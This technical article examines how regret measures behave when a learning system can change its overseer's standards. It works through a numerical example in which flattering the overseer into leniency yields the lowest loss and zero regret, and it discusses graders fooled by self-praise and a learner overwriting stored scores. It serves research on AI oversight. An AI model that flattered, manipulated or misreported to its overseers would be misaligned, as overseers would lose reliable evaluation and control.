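# Defining regret when the learner can influence the overseer's loss function

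## Regret, and overseers whose standards can change

Regret measures how much worse a learning system did than the best of a fixed set of alternatives. It is used in online learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system repeatedly acts and then receives a score. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, traces the idea to the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1951 proposed judging a choice by the gap between its result and that of the best choice in the same circumstances. James Hannan extended it in 1957 to games that the same players repeat many times. The word "regret" seems to have come from John Milnor. Savage disliked it, partly because it might suggest that the size of the loss always becomes known.

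That worry becomes serious when the overseer is a person, or a model standing in for one, and the system's outputs change how the overseer judges. With an alternative system, the overseer would have had different standards, and nobody has seen the scores that overseer would have given.

### Rounds, losses and comparators

An online learning problem runs for T rounds. In round t the learner, meaning the system under training or assessment, produces an output $a_t$ and receives a loss $\ell_t(a_t)$, a number between 0 and 1 that is low when the output is good. The sum of these numbers over all rounds is the cumulative loss. On its own it says little, because on a hard task every possible output would have lost heavily. Regret allows for the difficulty by subtracting what the best alternative would have lost:

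$$\text{Regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(a_t)-\min_{a\in A}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(a)$$

The set A is the comparator class. In the simplest case, each member gives the same output in every round. Arbital's *Online guarantees and AI control*, which applies regret guarantees to AI safety, suggests another possible class, made up of every strategy a living human could carry out. The choice of class matters because a learner can have low regret against poor alternatives and still perform badly.

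Regret usually keeps growing over time. If it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, the average shortfall per round (regret divided by T) shrinks towards zero, and the learner ends up doing about as well per round as the best fixed alternative. Researchers call such a learner "no-regret", even though its total regret may never stop rising. Orabona's opening example is a guessing game. In each round an opponent picks a number between 0 and 1, the learner guesses it, and the loss is the squared error. The best fixed guess in hindsight is the average of all the numbers. A learner that always guesses the average of the numbers so far has regret of at most 4 + 4 ln T, whatever the opponent picks. Its average shortfall per round is therefore at most about 0.22 over 100 rounds and 0.004 over 10,000.

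The problem is harder when the learner must choose from a few separate actions. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that no deterministic rule can succeed against every possible sequence of rewards. Suppose that in each round the action the rule selects has a reward of 0 and every other action has a reward of 1. The learner's total reward is 0, but at least one action went unchosen in at least half the rounds, so always choosing it would have received at least half the maximum reward. The average shortfall is therefore at least one half.

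Randomising solves this problem. The exponential weights algorithm chooses its action at random, giving more probability to actions with higher payoffs so far. For k actions, n rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1, its expected regret per round is at most $2\sqrt{\ln k/n}$. With four actions, this bound is 0.24 after 100 rounds and 0.02 after 10,000. The bound assumes that after each round the learner sees the payoff that every action would have had. An overseer who rates only the output in front of them gives the learner much less information, which the literature calls bandit feedback.

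### Oblivious and adaptive losses

Both guarantees compare the learner with an alternative on the same sequence of losses. In the classical model, the assumption that justifies this comparison, as Hartline states it, is that an action affects the payoff of its own round but not those of later rounds.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, make the assumption exact. "Adversary" is the field's word for whatever generates the losses, and it implies no ill will. They let the loss in round t depend on the whole history of outputs, so that it takes the form $\ell_t(a_1,\ldots,a_t)$. A loss sequence is oblivious if the earlier outputs make no difference, which is to say that

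$$\ell_t(a_1,\ldots,a_{t-1},a_t)=\ell_t(a'_1,\ldots,a'_{t-1},a_t)$$

for every pair of histories that end in the same output. Without that restriction it is adaptive. Oblivious losses may still vary from round to round. If an employer tells its raters to mark more strictly every month, the losses rise, but they would have risen in the same way for any learner, and the sequence stays oblivious.

Losses with a bounded memory, which depend only on the last few outputs, fall between the extremes. Feng and Loh (2018), in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*, discuss a simple case that adds 1 to the learner's loss whenever its output differs from the previous one. This loss has a memory of one round, so outputs before the previous one don't affect it.

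When the learner can influence the overseer, the losses are adaptive, often with a long memory. Arbital notes that when a human user scores an AI system's actions, an action might affect the user's judgments and so change the function that determines the payoff. Arora and colleagues proposed a separate measure for adaptive losses, policy regret, which evaluates each alternative by the losses it would itself have caused.

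### How outputs change an overseer

The simplest case is a human rater whose standards change while grading. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners grade a language model's attempts to pick out named entities in tweets. Two of them initially required every entity the model listed to be a proper noun. After reading outputs that met this rule to varying degrees, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Five of the nine reinterpreted a criterion to suit the model's behaviour, and the same five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues call this effect criteria drift.

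All nine practitioners worked on the same task, so the study cannot show how their criteria would have changed if another model had written the outputs. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar revisions among domain experts and lay users, and asks how much of this was genuine drift and how much was a response to the particular outputs they had read. Both explanations create the same problem for measuring regret, because the learner's earlier outputs help determine its later scores.

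Developers usually score a language model's outputs with a reward model, a second model trained to predict human ratings, rather than having people score every output. They may retrain the reward model on ratings of the learner's more recent outputs. The learner's past outputs then help determine which new ones score well, even if no rater has changed their mind. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe the same loop in systems that score outputs against a rubric, a written list of criteria. They warn that when the rubric and the learner change together, the risks include feedback loops and drifting criteria.

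A language model acting as judge can change without retraining, because earlier outputs and verdicts still in its context may affect its next verdict. *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a lasting memory to the process of revising the rubric. After each training step, one language model analyses the learner's outputs, and another writes the next rubric using the current rubric, a summary of the latest analyses, and records it retrieves from earlier in training. It may tighten criteria to stop a bad habit, set harder requirements once the learner has mastered the easier ones, or leave the rubric unchanged. A small model trained this way scored 41.6% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 38.8% for the strongest rival method. The questions have fixed answers, so easier marking cannot explain the gain.

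Designers have good reasons to let a rubric change. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of a chemistry question whose rubric awards marks for saying that limewater turns milky. An answer that says so and then wanders into irrelevant detail still earns full marks, and whoever wrote the rubric may not foresee the problem until such answers appear. Their method compares responses from the current learner with responses from a reference model, and a language model turns the differences into new criteria. Its instructions require every new criterion to be based on one of the responses. *RARE* (2026), a more recent method, replaces saturated criteria, which no longer distinguish one output from another, with checks on the remaining differences in quality. Both methods can score a response by criteria that the response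 itself prompted, whereas AMARIS scores the outputs of a step under the rubric already in force, and the revision takes effect later.

### Fooling the overseer and altering the record

A learner can also obtain a low loss without changing the overseer's standard. Rezaei and colleagues mention responses that contain self-praise, such as a claim that the advice that follows is the most relevant. Model graders often treated the claim as true. The criterion was still relevance, but the grader misapplied it to that response. A learner with access to the stored scores could even overwrite a loss of 0.6 with a 0 after the overseer had finished judging.

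One way to distinguish these cases from a change of standard is to have the overseer rescore an old, unrelated output. If the score moves by more than ordinary inconsistency would explain, the standard has changed. Self-praise in one answer or a falsified log entry does not change that score. The distinction is less clear when a deception lasts, because a false claim that the overseer continues to believe affects the scores of later outputs and so becomes part of the standard.

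A learner can change an overseer's standard with true claims as well as with flattery. If a mathematician marks down correct proofs because she misremembers a theorem, and one of the learner's outputs corrects her, she will mark differently afterwards. Most people would call that an improvement. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give an example in which an AI system can turn a user into a conspiracy theorist who then welcomes more of the same. They then keep the mathematics but change the story, and in some versions the influence looks desirable. They conclude that the formal structure alone may not settle which behaviour is right. A measure based only on losses and transitions between standards cannot distinguish teaching from manipulation unless someone supplies that distinction from outside.

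### Notation

Write θ for the overseer's standard, the state that fixes which loss each output receives, and $\ell_\theta(a)$ for the loss that an overseer with standard θ gives to output a. Carroll and colleagues use θ in much the same way, for everything about a person that bears on their evaluations, beliefs and emotions included. In their model the next θ depends, possibly with some chance involved, on the present one, on the state of the world and on the action. A simpler version without chance or an outside world is enough to show how the different measures of regret behave:

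$$\theta_{t+1}=g(\theta_t,a_t)$$

The function g maps the current standard and output to the next round's standard. Starting from $\theta_1$, the learner's outputs produce a sequence of standards $\theta_1,\theta_2,\ldots,\theta_T$, called the realised path, and the cumulative loss is $\sum_t \ell_{\theta_t}(a_t)$. Since $\theta_t$ depends on $a_1$ to $a_{t-1}$, this is an adaptive loss in the sense of Arora and colleagues. It becomes oblivious if g does not depend on the output. Under the equation, every change takes effect in the following round, as in AMARIS, so it excludes methods that revise the rubric before scoring the outputs that prompted the revision.

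### A running example

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. A learner answers questions for 100 rounds, and its overseer begins with a mistaken belief about the subject. Four outputs are available in every round:

- H, a plain honest answer that leaves the mistake alone
- F, a flattering answer
- E, an answer that explains the point the overseer has wrong
- D, an answer that antagonises the overseer

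The overseer starts with standard S and can end up with one of three others. The lax standard L rewards flattery, the informed standard I belongs to an overseer who has understood the correction, and the hostile standard B gives everything the worst possible score.

| Standard in force | H | F | E | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (initial) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| L (lax) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
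| I (informed) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B (hostile) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Next standard, starting from S | S | L | I | B |

The standard stays at S as long as the learner gives only H. The first F, E or D moves the overseer to L, I or B from the next round, and no later output moves it again. The overseer's memory is therefore unbounded, since a single F in round 1 still affects the loss in round 100. A learner that flatters in round 1 and is honest in the other 99 rounds has a total loss of 0.6 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.1.

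A learner that gives the same output in all 100 rounds has one of these totals:

| Output in every round | Standard in round 1, then in rounds 2–100 | Cumulative loss |
|---|---|---|
| H | S, then S | 100 × 0.2 = 20 |
| F | S, then L | 0.6 + 99 × 0 = 0.6 |
| E | S, then I | 0.4 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.3 |
| D | S, then B | 0.9 + 99 × 1 = 99.9 |

Constant flattery has by far the lowest total, 0.6, although the overseer initially rated F worse than both H and E. All of that 0.6 comes from round 1, the only round in which the original standard applied.

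## What ordinary regret measures when the overseer reacts

Constant flattery has the lowest total loss in the running example because it produces an overseer who likes flattery. The learner has chosen some of the circumstances in which the overseer scores it, yet external regret, the ordinary form of regret, treats all of those circumstances as given.

### External regret, term by term

For losses that depend on the whole history of outputs, Arora and colleagues give the standard definition. With constant alternatives, it is

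$$R_T=\max_{a\in A}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\ell_t(a_1,\ldots,a_{t-1},a_t)-\ell_t(a_1,\ldots,a_{t-1},a)\Big]$$

If the learner chooses at random, they average the sum over its random choices before taking the maximum.

The first term in the bracket is the loss the learner received in round t. The second is the loss if the alternative a replaces only the last output and the learner's earlier outputs stay the same. If the alternative is constant flattery, the formula uses $\ell_3(a_1,a_2,F)$ in round 3, although a learner that had flattered from the start would have received $\ell_3(F,F,F)$. In terms of the overseer's standard, the bracket is $\ell_{\theta_t}(a_t)-\ell_{\theta_t}(a)$, where both losses use the standard reached after the learner's real outputs.

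The bracket for round t correctly describes a switch in that round alone, since the overseer would have given the learner a loss of $\ell_{\theta_t}(a)$ if it had switched to a only then. But a switch in round 1 can change the standard in round 2, and the second bracket still uses the standard from the actual history. External regret adds up T separate one-round switches, each starting from that history, so the sum may differ from the result of playing a for all T rounds.

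The error can be large. Suppose the learner gives only honest answers for 100 rounds, so the overseer keeps the initial standard S. External regret assigns constant flattery a loss of 0.6 per round, or 60 in total. A learner that actually flattered in every round would lose 0.6 in total.

### The comparator that plays in secret

Arora and colleagues object that the second term describes an impossible situation, in which the overseer reacts to the learner's original outputs while the learner "secretly" gives different ones. They see no clear reason to use that quantity as a baseline. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) traces the problem to a benchmark that depends on the learner's own actions, and concludes that external regret has no natural interpretation when the adversary adapts.

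With a benchmark of this kind, a learner can lower its regret either by reducing its own loss or by increasing the loss that the formula assigns to the alternatives. The 2012 paper describes an algorithm that does the latter. It finds an action that always makes the adversary assign a loss of 1 to every action in the next round, then repeats that action forever. The learner's loss then grows at the same rate as the loss of every alternative, so its regret stops growing. By the usual definition this is a no-regret learner, even though it has learnt only to increase the loss assigned to the alternatives.

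In an even simpler case from the same paper, the loss is 0 in the first round, and the learner's first action fixes the loss for all later rounds at either 0 or 1, whatever the learner does next. A learner that makes the wrong first choice loses 1 in every later round. Its external regret is zero, because every other action would also have lost 1 in each of those rounds.

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues describe a payoff rule under which a learner can have low external regret only by accepting a very low payoff. This example weakens one possible defence of external regret, that low regret at least indicates sensible behaviour in ordinary cases, even if a few contrived learners exploit the measure.

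### External regret in the running example

Each row of the table shows a learner that gives the same output in all 100 rounds. The four middle columns contain the totals that external regret assigns to each constant output on that learner's realised path. The learner's own total is in bold.

| Learner's output | H | F | E | D | External regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H (honest) | **20** | 60 | 40 | 90 | 0 |
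| F (flattering) | 49.7 | **0.6** | 59.8 | 90 | 0 |
| E (explaining) | 29.9 | 89.7 | **10.3** | 90 | 0 |
| D (antagonising) | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.4 | **99.9** | 0.7 |

Only the bold figures are losses that a constant learner could receive. In the first three rows the learner's own total is the lowest, so its external regret is 0. The learner that always antagonises has a regret of 0.7, all from round 1, when D lost 0.9 and H would have lost 0.2. From round 2 the hostile overseer gives every output a loss of 1, so the brackets are all zero and the regret would still be 0.7 after a million rounds. Over 100 rounds the average regret is 0.007, far below the upper bound of 0.24 that the exponential weights algorithm guarantees with four outputs.

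Someone checking the raw loss would at least notice a problem with the antagonising learner, whose loss is 99.9, but not with the flattering learner, which has the lowest loss and no regret.

Learners that change their behaviour partway through produce stranger results. The learner that flatters once and is then honest for 99 rounds has a total loss of 50.1. Constant flattery would have lost only 0.6 on the same realised path, so the learner's external regret is 49.5. Nearly all of that regret comes from its honest answers to an overseer it had already made lax. If it had kept flattering, its regret would have been zero.

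A learner's external regret can also be negative. Suppose the learner is honest for 49 rounds and flatters for the remaining 51. The overseer keeps standard S through round 50 and is lax afterwards, so the learner loses 9.8 + 0.6 + 0 = 10.4. On this path constant flattery would have lost 30 and constant honesty 35, so the external regret is −19.6. Regret can also be negative with oblivious losses, when conditions change and the learner does better than any fixed action by adapting. Here, though, the learner caused the change it adapted to, and it scores better than a learner that left the overseer alone.

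External regret is well defined even when the overseer reacts to the learner, and anyone who knows the standard used in each round can calculate it. It measures how well the learner's outputs suited the standards the overseer ended up using. A learner can have zero regret whether it leaves the overseer's mistake alone, exploits it or corrects it.

### Stability and optimality in performative prediction

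Separate research has studied the same problem for predictive models. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. In their example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Write φ for a model and D(φ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying it. Perdomo and colleagues define the decoupled performative risk, $\mathrm{DPR}(\varphi,\varphi')$, as the expected loss of model φ′ on the data that φ produces. Two different notions of a good model follow:

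$$\text{stable: } \varphi\in\arg\min_{\varphi'}\mathrm{DPR}(\varphi,\varphi')\qquad\qquad \text{optimal: } \varphi\in\arg\min_{\varphi'}\mathrm{DPR}(\varphi',\varphi')$$

A performatively stable model is the best model for the data it produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each candidate model is evaluated on the data it would produce. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes stability as a form of irrefutability, because the data a stable predictor induces cannot show that the predictor is suboptimal.

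Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1. The forecast probability of heads is ½ + φX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εφX, where ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. Under squared error, the stable forecaster has φ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has φ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2 and X = 1, the stable forecast is 75%, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal forecast is 83%, although the true probability is 77%. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict, which reduces the expected squared error from 0.1875 to 0.1833.

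In that example the stable forecaster is the accurate one, but stability does not guarantee a good result. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the only stable model can be the worst one available, by an arbitrarily large margin. In a one-dimensional version of their construction, deploying a model φ produces the data point z = 0.75φ. The model's loss is −φz + φ²/2, which is −0.25φ² once it is deployed. Each retraining finds the best model for the latest data, which multiplies φ by 0.75. Starting from φ = 10, one retraining raises the loss from −25 to about −14. Further retraining moves φ toward the stable model, φ = 0, whose loss of 0 is the highest possible. They compare stable models to people in an echo chamber, who hear their ideas confirmed and learn little about whether those ideas are reasonable outside it.

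Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models lie close together when the loss is strongly convex and models influence the data only weakly. Miller and colleagues reply that the bound on this distance is often too loose to rule anything out. The bound would not help with the running example anyway, because a single output permanently moves the overseer to a different standard.

The two definitions there apply if we treat each constant behaviour as a model and the standard it leads to as its data. The honest answer has the lowest loss under S, flattery under the lax standard, and explanation under the informed standard. All four outputs lose 1 under the hostile standard, so antagonising the overseer ties for best. Every constant behaviour is therefore stable. Only flattery is optimal, with a long-run loss of 0 per round, compared with 0.1 for explanation and 0.2 for honesty.

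### From low regret to stability

In *From Fairness to Infinity*, Dwork, Hays and colleagues (2024) connect these definitions to regret. Their online algorithms predict which links will form in a social network, and the predictions may influence both who appears later and which links they form. The regret guarantee compares the algorithm with alternatives on the data the algorithm itself induced, which they interpret as an online version of performative stability. For optimality, the comparison would have to evaluate each alternative on the data that would have resulted from using it. They call this "inherently a counterfactual statement" and say their algorithms do not guarantee it.

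*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) turns the connection into a general theorem. If any online algorithm runs for T rounds and one of its T models is chosen uniformly at random, the resulting mixture is stable to within the algorithm's average external regret. This means that no single model would beat the mixture by more than that amount on the data the mixture produced. The theorem needs no assumption about how the data depend on the models, and the paper extends it to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models. The extension matters for overseers with a memory, because the original framework assumes that a model produces the same data whenever it is deployed. In the running example, the overseer responds differently to an honest answer after seeing one flattering answer.

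The mixture is needed because a single stable model may not exist. Suppose the learner guesses a number between 0 and 1, and the target is 0 if the guess is above ½ and 1 otherwise. Every guess produces a target that some other guess would fit better. Repeated retraining alternates between 0 and 1 and has a squared error of 1 in every round. A learner that alternates between 0.5 and 0.51 has an average squared error of about 0.255. The best fixed guess on its data, 0.5, has an average squared error of 0.25, so the mixture is stable to within about 0.005.

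Farina and Perdomo present stability as a protection against runaway feedback loops, in which a developer keeps retraining because the latest data always favour a different model. This protection has limited value for an overseer. Once a learner has made the overseer lax, continued flattery is stable because nothing in the data favours a change. Constant antagonism is also stable over 100 rounds, to within 0.007.

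*Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) instead measures regret against the performatively optimal model. It notes that methods which converge to stable models do not in general achieve sublinear regret by this measure. After deploying φ, a learner that knows the loss function can calculate every other model's loss on D(φ), but it does not see the data that another model would have produced. The paper's algorithm deploys different models to explore those responses, and its guarantee assumes that similar models produce similar data. In the running example, the learner would have to flatter the overseer to find out how a flattered overseer scores, and it could not then restore the original overseer.

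### Two guarantees for an agent whose payoffs it can affect

Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who wrote the Arbital article on online guarantees, distinguishes two ways of playing such a game. In each round, an agent receives an input x, gives an output y, and then learns a payoff function f, which specifies what each possible output would have earned. The agent can predict f and choose the output with the highest expected payoff. Or it can predict what f would be after each possible output, and choose the output with the highest expected payoff once its effect on f is included.

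Each method has a matching guarantee that the agent does almost as well as the best algorithm in the comparison class. The first guarantee holds for any fixed sequence of inputs and payoff functions, and the second holds for any fixed sequence of inputs and mappings from outputs to payoff functions. Christiano considers the first typically easier to obtain. One reason is that the agent can score every output under f once f is known. When f depends on the output, the agent sees only the function that its own output produced, and it may have to try other outputs to learn which functions they produce.

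Christiano also writes, in a parenthesis and without argument, that guarantees of the first kind "seem more useful for AI control". A plausible reason is that an agent using the second method always compares outputs by how they would affect the user's judgments. An agent using the first method treats the payoff function as a fact to predict and never makes that comparison, so it has no reason to choose an output in order to change those judgments.

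This reasoning works less well if the prediction of f depends on what the agent expects itself to do. Suppose, unlike in the running example, that the overseer's standard changes before the overseer scores the output that changed it. The first-round losses would then be 0.2 for H under S, 0 for F under the lax standard, 0.1 for E under the informed standard, and 1 for D. An agent using the second method compares these four losses and flatters. An agent using the first method has several self-confirming options. If it expects to be honest, it predicts S, under which honesty is best, and if it expects to flatter, it predicts the lax standard, under which flattery is best. These outcomes are the stable points of performative prediction, and nothing in the first method makes the agent choose the honest one.

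When changes take effect only in the next round, as in the running example, the standard that scores an output is set before the learner gives it. The current output therefore can't affect the current payoff function, and Christiano's two guarantees, read literally, are equivalent. To cover delayed influence, the mapping would have to take the whole history of outputs as its input, which would make the second guarantee a bound on policy regret.

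The first guarantee, a bound on external regret, can still hold when losses react to the learner. Arora and colleagues' 2012 paper cites such a bound for EXP3, an algorithm that receives only the score of the output it gave. With four outputs, the average regret over 10,000 rounds is at most about 0.06 per round, even if the losses depend on everything the algorithm has done.

Exponential weights, applied to the running example, illustrates what such a bound permits. We assume that after each round the learner sees how the current overseer would have scored all four outputs. The algorithm has no model of the overseer and does not plan. It starts by giving each output a probability of one quarter, so there is a 75% chance that its first output changes the overseer's standard. With a learning rate of 0.12, a reasonable choice for 100 rounds, the chance that its first six outputs are all honest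 answers is below one in a thousand. In about a third of runs, the first output other than H is flattery. In those runs the overseer becomes lax, flattery then has the lowest loss, and by round 100 the algorithm typically chooses it more than 99% of the time. The regret bound still holds, because it covers every sequence of losses, including those that the algorithm's own outputs caused.

Christiano's preference is therefore better supported as a claim about algorithms than about guarantees. An algorithm that treats each loss function as given will not plan to influence the overseer. It may still do so by accident, and developers who keep the training runs with the lowest losses may then select for that influence. A bound on external regret does not show which kind of algorithm produced the outputs, because two learners with the same outputs have the same losses and the same external regret.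 For example, one learner might flatter in round 1 by chance and continue because flattery now scores well, while another might flatter in round 1 to make the overseer lax.

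## Policy regret and the reward for changing the overseer

External regret evaluates every alternative using the overseer that the learner produced, while policy regret evaluates each alternative using the overseer that alternative would have produced.

### Each alternative on its own path

Arora and colleagues define policy regret as the learner's loss minus the loss it would have had by following the best alternative from the first round onwards. With constant alternatives, this is

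$$P_T=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(a_1,\ldots,a_t)\Big]-\min_{a\in A}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(a,\ldots,a)$$

The expectation averages over the learner's random choices. The last term replaces every output in the history with the alternative a, whereas external regret replaces only the latest one, so the loss of constant flattery in round 3 is now $\ell_3(F,F,F)$.

The same definition can use standards. Write $\theta^a_t$ for the standard the overseer would have had in round t if the learner had given output a in every earlier round. This path starts from the same place as the real one, so $\theta^a_1=\theta_1$, and then follows $\theta^a_{t+1}=g(\theta^a_t,a)$. For a learner that does not randomise,

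$$P_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{\theta_t}(a_t)-\min_{a\in A}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{\theta^a_t}(a)$$

Every loss in the policy regret formula could have occurred, which is not true of external regret. If the losses are oblivious, the loss functions are the same whatever the learner does, so the two measures agree. Any gap between them is therefore due to the learner's influence on the overseer.

The table compares them for the four constant learners over 100 rounds.

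| Output in every round | Cumulative loss | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| F (flattering) | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| E (explaining) | 10.3 | 0 | 9.7 |
| H (honest) | 20 | 0 | 19.4 |
| D (antagonising) | 99.9 | 0.7 | 99.3 |

Policy regret corrects the antagonising learner's score the most. It evaluates the alternatives against an overseer that never became hostile, and the learner's bad first move counts against it in all 100 rounds. A learner can no longer improve its score by making the alternatives look worse, because its outputs don't affect the benchmark.

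Policy regret also changes the assessment of the learner that is honest for 49 rounds and then flatters for 51. Its external regret was −19.6, as though it had outperformed every alternative, but its policy regret is 10.4 − 0.6 = 9.8. That is the loss from its 49 honest rounds, so by this measure its mistake was not flattering sooner.

### Flattery as the benchmark

Each regret is measured against 0.6, the total loss of constant flattery. The honest learner has a regret of 19.4 because it leaves the overseer's standard alone instead of making it lax. The explaining learner has a regret of 9.7 because it corrects the overseer's mistake and doesn't make the standard lax either.

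The benchmark is the same for every learner, so policy regret ranks learners by cumulative loss. Subtracting that benchmark, 0.6, helps show how much of a loss was avoidable, but not whether a low loss came from good outputs or from an overseer whose standards had fallen.

Removing flattery from the comparator class doesn't solve this. Explanation then becomes the best alternative, with a loss of 10.3, and the honest learner's regret falls to 9.7. But a learner that flatters anyway still loses only 0.6, so its regret is −9.7, the best score of all. The comparator class sets the loss that the learner is compared against, but it doesn't restrict what the learner does. To make flattery score badly, the designer has to change the losses that flattery receives.

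How attractive flattery is depends on the number of rounds. It costs 0.4 more than honesty in round 1, when the original standard still applies, and saves 0.2 in every later round. The cumulative losses are:

| Rounds | H | E | F | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 9.9 |
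| 100 | 20 | 10.3 | 0.6 | 99.9 |

For one or two rounds, the totals rank the outputs as the initial overseer would. Honesty, explanation and flattery tie after three rounds, and from the fourth round their order reverses. The only difference between the third row and the fourth is that the learner has one more round to benefit from the new standard; the outputs and the overseer are the same.

### Why no learner can guarantee low policy regret

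For external regret, algorithms such as exponential weights have guarantees that hold for every sequence of losses. Arora and colleagues prove that no such guarantee exists for policy regret. Their proof is the case, already described, in which the first output fixes all later losses. For any learner, including one that randomises, they choose those losses so that its policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds:

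1. Pick an output y that the learner gives in round 1 with some probability p greater than zero.
2. In round 1, give every output a loss of 0.
3. From round 2 onwards, give every output a loss of 1 if the learner's first output was y, and a loss of 0 if it was anything else.
4. With probability p the learner starts with y and then loses 1 in each of the remaining T − 1 rounds. Its expected loss is p(T − 1), which the paper rounds to pT.
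5. An alternative that always gives some other output loses nothing, so the learner's policy regret is also p(T − 1).

The learner's external regret is still zero. If there are k possible outputs, at least one has a probability of 1/k or more in round 1. Choosing that output as y makes the policy regret at least (T − 1)/k. With four outputs, this lower bound is 24.75 over 100 rounds and about 2,500 over 10,000, so it stays near a quarter per round however long the learner runs.

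More feedback would not help, even if the learner saw the loss of every output in every round. The learner makes its only relevant choice before it receives any feedback, and nothing it does afterwards affects the loss.

The construction depends on the learner, because y must be an output that the learner might give first. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee but does not imply that every learner does badly against every overseer. In the running example, a learner that always flatters has no policy regret. But a learner without prior knowledge of the overseer cannot tell that flattery is the best first move, and the initial overseer rates it worse than both honesty and explanation.

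An overseer whose standard changes permanently creates the same difficulty as the losses in the proof. Exponential weights chooses its first output at random, so it has a 25% chance of antagonising the overseer in round 1. If it does, its policy regret over 100 rounds is 99.3, whatever it outputs afterwards. Every sequence of outputs in the example loses at least 0.6 over 100 rounds, so low losses in the other runs cannot offset this regret. The expected policy regret is at least 24.8, and it grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

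Linear policy regret can also arise without irreversible changes. Arora and colleagues describe losses designed to defeat EXP3, the algorithm that learns only from the score of the output it gave. The adversary copies EXP3's calculations and sets the loss of each output equal to the probability that EXP3 will choose it. EXP3 ends up choosing uniformly, so with four outputs it loses about a quarter per round. If a learner gave the same output every time, its total loss would grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

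Sublinear bounds on policy regret become possible again when the adversary's memory is bounded.

### When low policy regret excludes low external regret

Low policy regret does not guarantee low external regret, even though policy regret looks like the stricter measure. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues prove that under some payoff rules, every learner with sublinear regret by one measure has linear regret by the other.

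Their proof uses two actions, 0 and 1, and payoffs, so higher numbers are better. In the simplest version, the payoff depends on the current action and the previous two:

- If all three are 1, the payoff is ½.
- If the previous two are 1 and the current one is 0, the payoff is 1.
- In every other case, the payoff is 0.

A learner that always plays 1 earns ½ per round after the first two rounds. No strategy earns more in the long run, because every payoff of 1 requires an action that makes the next two payoffs 0. The learner's policy regret is therefore negligible. But switching to 0 in any single round would have earned 1 in that round, so its external regret is about T/2.

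To reduce its external regret, the learner has to play 0 almost every time the previous two actions were 1. It then earns at most a third per round, so its policy regret is at least about T/6. The paper's stronger claim, that the average payoff of such a learner must shrink to zero, is false, because repeating the sequence 1, 1, 0 earns a third per round with no external regret. The two measures are still incompatible, because a third per round is less than a half.

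The running example has no such conflict. Constant flattery has zero regret by both measures, so requiring a learner to do well on both would not exclude it.

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues argue that the conflict between external regret and policy regret may not arise when the adversary is another player pursuing its own interests. They study repeated games in which both players use stable algorithms with low external regret. An algorithm is stable, as exponential weights and EXP3 are, if changing the opponent's last few actions only slightly changes the probabilities it assigns to its own actions. Each player's policy regret then exceeds its external regret by at most a term that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, T. This is because a stable opponent would have behaved much the same after a slightly different recent history, so the two benchmarks are nearly equal.

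This result offers limited reassurance about overseers. An overseer that becomes lax after a single flattering answer is not stable. The theorem also uses a version of policy regret that replaces only the learner's last m actions and keeps the earlier history. This version agrees with the full definition when the overseer's memory is no longer than m, but it misses most of the effect of a permanent change. With m = 2, the learner that always antagonises the overseer has a policy regret of 1.5, compared with 99.3 under the full definition. This regret all comes from the first two rounds, because from round 3 onwards the comparison keeps the original hostile act in the history, so every alternative loses 1.

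### The settled response to a fixed policy

Recent work makes bounded memory part of the definition. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, considers games made up of many episodes, each with several steps, in which both players see only part of the state. The learner chooses a policy $\pi^t$ for episode t, and the adversary responds with a policy of its own:

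$$g^t=R(\pi^{t-m+1},\ldots,\pi^t)$$

The map R stays the same throughout, and it takes only the learner's last m policies as input. Once the learner has used a policy π for m episodes in a row, the adversary's behaviour settles at $R_\infty(\pi)=R(\pi,\ldots,\pi)$, which Arora calls the stationary response. Write $V^\pi(g)$ for the expected reward in an episode. The policy regret is then

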